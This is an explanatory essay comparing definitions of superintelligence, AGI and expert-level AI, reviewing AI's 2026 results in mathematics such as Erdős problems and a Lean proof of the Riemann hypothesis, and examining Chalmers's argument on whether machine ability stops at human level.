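# Will AI reach superintelligence, and what if it stops at the level of human experts?

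## What would count as superintelligence, and what as expert-level AI?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual fields. Expert-level AI matches skilled human professionals across most intellectual work without greatly exceeding the best of them. Researchers, company executives and forecasters disagree about whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off around expert level. They disagree partly about machines and the nature of intelligence, but a surprising amount of the disagreement is about definitions. People put the threshold in different places, so the same system can count as superintelligent under one definition and expert-level under another.

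A third term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes this worse. It loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but nearly everyone who forecasts it gives their own definition first.

### The main definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the modern term, superintelligence, for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. He left open what the intellect runs on and whether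 it is conscious.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. The lowest, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The higher levels are percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent and literate in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks.

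The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but gives no test for "significantly". Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

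Forecasters need criteria they can check. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, largely replaces the word AGI with a series of milestones. The early milestones concern only AI research and include "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions and at choosing and interpreting experiments. The later ones cover intellectual work in general.

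The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with a limit on cost. However, a footnote describes the AGI question as being about top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could outperform 90% of accountants and still do worse than the best one, so a respondent's date could depend on which definition they had in mind.

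| Source | Term | Whom AI must match or beat | By how much | In how many fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | At least equal | Most cognitive tasks |
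| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI | The 90th percentile of skilled adults | At least equal | Most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | Exceptional AGI | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | At least equal | Most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | Artificial superintelligence | Every human | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | All humans | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
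| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | An AI project's entire coding staff | Equal output, on 5% of the project's computing power | Coding |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | The project's top researcher | Equal research taste | AI research, including coding |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligent AI Researcher | The project's top researcher | Twice the gap between the top and the median researcher | AI research, including coding |
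| AI Futures Project | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Top human experts | At least equal | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Artificial Superintelligence | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Any margin, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of its useful non-physical tasks |

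Two people can agree completely about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because definitions of AGI set different thresholds. Morris and colleagues placed other people's definitions on their scale of performance levels. Several matched "Competent", the median. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was closer to "Exceptional", the 99th percentile.

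### Whom, by how much, and in how many fields

The AI Futures Project places what it calls Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI one milestone short of superintelligence. Such an AI only has to match the leading specialists in each field. But no person is a leading specialist in everything, so it would already have a wider range of expertise than any human has ever had.

A team is harder to outperform than any of its members. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading autonomous systems, compares systems at its top level with "expert ensembles" working under the same constraints. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and the second standard is much harder to meet.

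A person or team with access to AI is an even harder comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They give the example of a self-driving car, which is usefully compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. But if the human may always use the latest AI, the bar rises with every new model. If the human may use even the system being tested, the system wins only once the human adds nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by freezing its human baseline at 2025 performance, though that baseline is not quite unaided because many professionals were using chatbots by then.

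The margin by which AI outperforms people matters as much. Morris and colleagues' top level sets no minimum margin, so a system that was slightly better than the world's best people at most tasks would count as artificial superintelligence. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* uses a separate term for AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and treats this as a stage that could last years. The essay also distinguishes winning reliably from winning by a large margin. The best chess program beats the best player practically every time, but its advantage in skill is much smaller than computers' enormous advantage at multiplying large numbers.

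The AI Futures Project is the only one of these groups to put a number on "much better". It places people on a scale of standard deviations from the median researcher, and defines the Superintelligent AI Researcher by

s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)].

The median sits at zero, so s(AI) = 3 × s(top). Suppose the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 740. The AI must then be nine standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, that is roughly one person in nine billion billion, which is tens of millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. The group knows this, and asks readers to imagine drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths. The definition is clear, but nobody could check it directly, because no human data exist near that part of the curve.

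For general superintelligence, the group applies the same doubling of the gap to 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after giving the system a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It also redefines the median professional as the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college-entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would differ between a small, highly selected profession and a large one.

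To test the margin, the Kardashev-style scale divides the machine's average lead over the experts in each family of tasks by the standard error of that lead. The standard error is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine passes if the ratio is at least some chosen value, such as 2. The ratio is useful for judging how sure testers can be that a lead exists, but it doesn't measure how large the lead is. If the lead is 1 point and the spread is 10, the standard error over 100 tasks is 1 and the ratio is 1, so the machine fails. Over 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and the ratio is 2, so the same machine passes with the same lead.

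Definitions also differ on how broad a machine's abilities must be. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence covers "practically every field"; in a later piece for Edge he wrote of every significant cognitive domain, which leaves less room for a weak spot. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what percentage of tasks a general system must master, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people are also uneven yet count as generally intelligent. Their scale has five levels of performance above "no AI" but only two of breadth, narrow and general, as the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades breadth in steps, one of which is operating successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains.

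Small differences in the wording of a definition can determine whether a system meets it. A system that was very bad at one small occupation but excelled at all the others could meet a standard of 95% of remote jobs. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's criterion, which covers every occupation. The definitions mostly leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as a bonus, so a system could rank as superintelligent on their scale even if it couldn't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

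### Faster, more numerous, or smarter

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

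*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, compares the forms to ways of being a better baker, who may bake a cake sooner, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In the guide's example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. More people help when a task splits into parts, but they must spend effort communicating, which a single fast mind avoids. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so they could all do the same things in the long run, though they are good at different tasks in the short run.

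Suppose a developer has a system that is slightly better than the 90th-percentile professional in every field, but not as good as the best in any. The developer runs a million copies, each at ten times human speed. Even if the copies run only during office hours, they do ten million expert-years of work per calendar year. Would this count as superintelligence?

The million copies count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's criterion, provided they cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and a single copy would also qualify. They do not count as superintelligence under the AI Futures Project's current milestones, or even as the step before it, because those milestones compare quality and every copy is worse than the best human. The same group's older "superhuman coder" milestone required the productivity of a company whose coders were all as good as its best, ran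 30 times faster, and came in 30 copies each. For a company with 1,000 coders, this means 30,000 coders at 30 times speed, or 900,000 coder-years of work a year. The million copies supply eleven times that volume, at a third of the speed and with somewhat less skill. They would probably meet the older milestone wherever volume can make up for the lower speed and skill. The group has since dropped the speed and the number of copies from its headline definitions.

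On Morris and colleagues' scale, the rating of an expert-level AI that works faster than people depends on whether the test is timed. Each copy stays at "Expert" if everyone has unlimited time, but it may outscore every living human if the test measures how much they finish in an hour.

Bostrom's 1998 and 2014 definitions give different answers. In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He did allow an ensemble of networked computers. The million copies would therefore have to work as one mind much smarter than the best human, which a crowd of merely good physicists may never be. Under his 2014 scheme, there is a strong case for calling the copies a collective superintelligence. There is also a decent case for calling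 them a speed superintelligence, if ten times as fast counts as "much faster", but they would not be a quality superintelligence.

The Second Thoughts essay predicts diminishing returns from a million Einsteins working on one project, with many of them doing routine work or waiting for experiments to finish. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets the minimum for superintelligence at many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, each much more capable than the top human expert. A million copies of an expert-level AI would not meet that last condition, so if superintelligence means greatly exceeding the best people in each field, they would still count as expert-level AI.

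### How models learn, and why their abilities are uneven

A current language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text written mostly by people. An algorithm compares each prediction with what actually comes next and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of how people reason, because all of these help with prediction. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks, the results are scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human judges, from a second model that imitates them, or from a verifiable reward, which is a check that a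 machine can run, such as whether an answer passes a test or a proof is valid. With a verifiable reward, the model needs no human answer to copy.

An AI system can surpass experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern often called "jaggedness". One likely reason is that automated checks are plentiful in programming and mathematics but scarce in fields such as diplomacy. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks. Chatbots' abilities have changed a great deal since then but remain uneven. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using a psychological theory that divides human cognition into separate abilities. They concluded that these models did impressively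 on difficult benchmarks but still lacked many of the core abilities necessary for human-like general intelligence.

Their result is a single score from 0 to 100%, which can hide differences that would be obvious to an employer. For example, if ten abilities are weighted equally, a system that is half as good as an educated adult at all ten would score 50%, and so would a system that equals the adult at five and cannot do the other five at all.

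A deeper objection is that intelligence has no single scale. There is a case for one in humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a general factor called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have argued over "general intelligence" in machines largely without reference to that literature. The omission matters because g describes how scores vary together across people, who share a kind of brain and a roughly similar upbringing that machines lack. Successive models have tended to improve at many things together, which is some evidence for a single scale. But developers choose what to train, and the abilities need not keep improving together or stop at the same level.

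If an AI system's abilities are uneven, the most important part of a definition is whether it covers "most" fields or "every" field. A system can meet a standard for most fields despite doing poorly in a few, but a standard for every field includes its weakest one. A sufficiently uneven system could therefore be artificial superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' definition and fail to be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's.

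## In which fields does AI already surpass human experts?

The clearest cases of AI succeeding where human experts had failed are in mathematics. In 2026, AI models settled several problems that had been open for decades. In November, a mathematician working with one of these models released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In other fields the evidence is usually a test score, and its meaning depends on which human experts the AI was compared with and how much time they had.

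### Erdős problems under a fixed budget

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing problems, and the unsolved ones have become an informal test of AI. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website, which in September 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. They vary enormously. As Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains, some are central to whole subfields, while others attracted so little attention that a modest effort was enough to solve them. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

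A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed.

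In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers about the problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

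But outsiders didn't know how many problems the models had failed on, how much computing the successes took, or how much mathematicians had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint in a 2026 lecture. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that addresses most of it. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model worked alone, without internet access, and had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a small program check every logical step.

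A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Because the budgets and set-ups varied, the five successes are better read as a sign of what the model can do with more spending than as a success rate comparable to the 3% achieved under fixed limits.

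| Problem | Question, roughly | Outcome for Erdős's conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, how small can the largest number be? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
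| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern such that the densest networks avoiding it have about n^α links? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two work. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have 16 different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number, N, must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra's counterexample shows that no fixed fraction works. For any ε > 0, however small, there are suitable sets with N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ for arbitrarily large n. This solution doesn't count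 towards the 3%, because even the cheaper of the two successful attempts cost more than the $300 limit.

Astra scored 3%, but its 66 failures don't place it below human experts. Bloom picked only unsolved problems, so every mathematician who had tried them, with no time limit, had scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom ran no human group under the models' limits, but a good professional given three days on each problem would very probably have solved none of them. Astra's two successes don't make it the better mathematician overall, because the test leaves out everything that people have solved and a model might not.

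The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, has the opposite bias. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had already solved, with short, unpublished proofs. The human score was 100% by construction, and the contributors had as long as they needed. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer received a passing grade. So current systems can do much of what research mathematicians do, and occasionally something that no mathematician had managed.

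Results keep coming quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release of manuscripts by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, which OpenAI published on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. These numbers don't give a success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI chose what to publish. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even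 approximately.

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of the error rate in the remainder, because specialists need far longer than that to read hundreds of research papers.

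Mathematicians complained about more than correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area. He found only seven relevant, and just one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he had seen were better than others at citing earlier authors. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

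A human expert who solved even a few of these problems would have a distinguished career, but journals would return many of these write-ups if they submitted them. The manuscripts are strong evidence that the model is good at finding proofs, and much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a mathematician's job.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked the company's model, Claude, to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the attempt failed, but an unreleased research version improved a longstanding lower bound on the proportion of zeros that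 satisfy the hypothesis.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could read. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven not to accept an invalid argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

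Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to check that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Two comparison tools showed that the statement matched the definition already in Mathlib, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Sutherland separately compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all the wider classes that mathematicians care about. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* still treated the proof as unconfirmed in late November, although by then its logical correctness was about as certain as formal checking can make it.

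The proof also bears on one of OpenAI's October claims, that its model had shown the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. That follows immediately if the real part is always 1/2, but OpenAI's own argument could still contain a mistake.

Mathematicians are taking longer to accept the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. In early December it had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, mathematicians used to convince each other that a theorem was true by explaining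 why, but Lean can show that a theorem is true without that explanation.

Alpöge, a professional mathematician, and Claude together succeeded where everyone else who had worked on the problem over 167 years had failed, but this doesn't show that AI alone surpassed the experts. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of them beyond his expertise. Claude had failed in an earlier attempt, and there are at least two possible explanations for the change. The model may have improved, or Alpöge's direction may have made the difference. Nobody tested which it was by giving the November model the problem without Alpöge.

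On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released his own attempted proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI, according to a bdnews24 report, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). His draft was incomplete, and people using AI soon found possible problems in it. This is only one case, but it is the closest available comparison with work done without AI on this problem.

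Credit is harder to assign for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI claimed a solution to one case in September and said its model had worked for about 88 hours, plus 17 hours on formalisation and verification. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is true, the solution also relied on a good deal of human work that the 88 hours don't include.

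### The claim that models exceed "domain experts"

*AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (gentic.news, March 2026) describes an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that compares AI with people across many benchmarks. The Lab used a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. It added human groups to the scale, from online crowd workers to specialists with doctorates and the top performers in their fields. The Lab estimates that the best models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It projected that they would pass top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

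The result covers only technical and scientific benchmarks, so it supports the claim that models answer such questions better than the specialists who took the same kinds of test. Human scores were sparse, and researchers had collected them inconsistently. Someone who scores well on chemistry questions may well also write good chemistry papers, but the scale measures only how well they answer the questions.

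The single scale also assumes that a task is equally difficult for everyone, but some benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The Lab ran its analysis both with and without these benchmarks. Leaving them out makes the data fit the scale better, but it also removes some of the best evidence that people still outperform AI at some tasks.

AI's 2026 results in mathematics are also hard to place on a single scale. About a year before the projected crossing date in 2027, models solved problems that the top performers had failed to solve, but they still wrote papers that ordinary specialists would have rejected. The 2027 date is best read as the point at which benchmark scores would reach a human level estimated from few measurements, if the trend continues.

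### How a high score can overstate expertise

Open problems have an unusual advantage as tests because people have already tried to solve them. Most other tests need a human comparison group, whose time is expensive. An expert who fails a question in one hour might solve it in a day with books and a colleague's help. Models often work for much longer than that, and one of Astra's successful attempts at problem 1 took 84 hours. A time-limited expert's score is a fair comparison only if the job itself has the same time limit.

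For long tasks, evaluators can instead measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time might complete only much shorter ones 80% of the time, and an employer would usually care more about the 80% horizon. The measure stops working once a model completes nearly every task in the test. If the longest tasks take a person two days, the test can't show whether the model's horizon is three days or three months.

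Small failure rates add up in work with many steps, such as operating a computer or testing the security of a network. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake in any of them. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes about 55% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes about 21%. The average share of steps completed would look excellent in both cases. Reliability also varied in the Erdős tests, where Astra solved problem 74 on all six attempts but problems 548 and 571 on only one attempt in three. One success is enough to solve an open problem, but a company that wants its accounts done every month needs a model that succeeds nearly every time.

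Automatic scoring can be too generous. HorizonMath, another collection of open problems, accepts some answers because they match a numerical value to high precision, but says they are best regarded as conjectures until somebody proves them. Faulty test items can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch removed two problems from a different benchmark in July 2026 because the checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. The ten "unsolved" problems of October 2025, by contrast, made models look better than they were.

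### Where the lead is clear, and whether checking explains it

AI most clearly surpasses experts at finding proofs of precisely stated claims. Its best results go beyond anything people had managed, but most of its attempts at problems that difficult still fail. Nobody has shown a similar lead in explaining a proof or judging whether it matters.

It is less clear whether AI surpasses experts at choosing which questions to study. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures problem solving, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this, but the company did not answer.

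AI's lead over experts seems to depend simply on whether a program can check the work. Lean can verify a proof, for example, but no program can tell whether a paper is illuminating. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments with little harm if a machine discards them and keeps the one that works. The same checks can also serve as verifiable rewards in training.

However, checking can't be the whole explanation. All 68 Erdős conjectures came with the same near-perfect checker, but Astra failed on 66 of them within the budget. The Riemann hypothesis was just as checkable in August, when Claude failed, as it was in November. Automatic checking isn't strictly necessary either. Models did well on First Proof, although the answers were in ordinary mathematical prose that human referees had to grade.

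Requiring formal proofs can even understate a model's ability. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model that found the 18-page proof but couldn't write it in Lean would have scored zero on Epoch's test.

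## Is human ability a natural stopping point for machines?

Machines have surpassed the best people at chess, Go and finding some kinds of proof. If they level off at expert ability in most other fields, something must stop them there. It could be a law of physics, a property of intelligence, or a limit in how people build AI.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case that nothing will stop them. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Expert-level AI falls somewhere between AI and AI+, and AI++ is a much higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence. The argument runs:

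1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Someone who expects AI to stop at expert level accepts the equivalence premise and rejects the extension premise.

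Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that the brain does things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same physical processes. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. This argument is weaker, because intelligence may have evolved by an extraordinary fluke, and intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where it evolved however unlikely that was. In his reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave evolution only a secondary role because of this objection.

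Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a person is no smarter than the person. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

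The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI, which he defines as at least as intelligent as the average person, to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. But that extension has to cover the whole upper half of the human range, so whether it is small depends on how wide the range is. A method that works by imitating people could also improve steadily and still level off near human ability, depending on what the training data contain.

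The amplification premise rests on I. J. Good's idea that better designers can create even better ones. Chalmers saw that this needs a further assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

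A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a good test of the reasoning, which is to imagine a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training other teachers. By Good's logic, this teacher should set off a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects that, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different. The best available answer is that AI designers can change the learner itself, which teachers can't.

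Chalmers listed the ways in which the whole argument could fail:

| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on intelligence | People are already near the highest possible level | Unlikely, since evolution would have had to stop near the limit by chance |
| Failure to take off | Higher levels exist, but people cannot build systems that reach them | Unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves on the last by less | Perhaps the most serious structural obstacle |
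| Weak links between abilities | AI gets much better at programming, say, but not at science or diplomacy | An open question, though he expected enough links to matter |
| Disasters and shortages | War, accidents or a lack of resources stop the research | Possible |
| Unwillingness or prevention | People, or the AI systems themselves, choose not to build successors | The most likely defeater |

Only the last two rows are what Chalmers called defeaters, meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Every step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET after hearing Chalmers speak, complained that this phrase excused any possible obstacle and that Chalmers wouldn't define his terms. The published paper answers both complaints reasonably well. It defines the terms, and a natural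 limit on intelligence would still refute the argument, though a legal ban on superintelligence would not. If governments enforced such a ban, AI might stop at expert level even if there were no natural limit.

### Brains and computers as physical objects

Physics gives the simplest reason to doubt that people are near a limit. Bostrom's 2014 book made a well-known comparison between brains and computers, and the approximate figures are these:

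| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of basic steps | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A processor runs through a few billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | About 1.4 kilograms, and it must fit in a skull | 100,000 chips or more in the largest data centres |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one widely used AI chip |
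| Copying | Nobody can copy a brain, and a new expert needs decades of upbringing and training | Copying a trained model takes as long as copying a large file |
| Sharing knowledge | Speech carries some tens of bits a second | Fast links carry hundreds of billions of bits a second |

Signal speed limits how large a thinking system can be. Suppose any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. A system wired with the fastest nerve fibres can then be at most 60 centimetres across, but one wired with optical fibre can be 1,000 kilometres across.

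Brains are far more energy-efficient than machines. A data centre that draws 500 megawatts uses as much power as 25 million brains. This makes machine thinking expensive, but a company can buy more electricity to expand it, whereas a person can't increase their brain's capacity by eating more.

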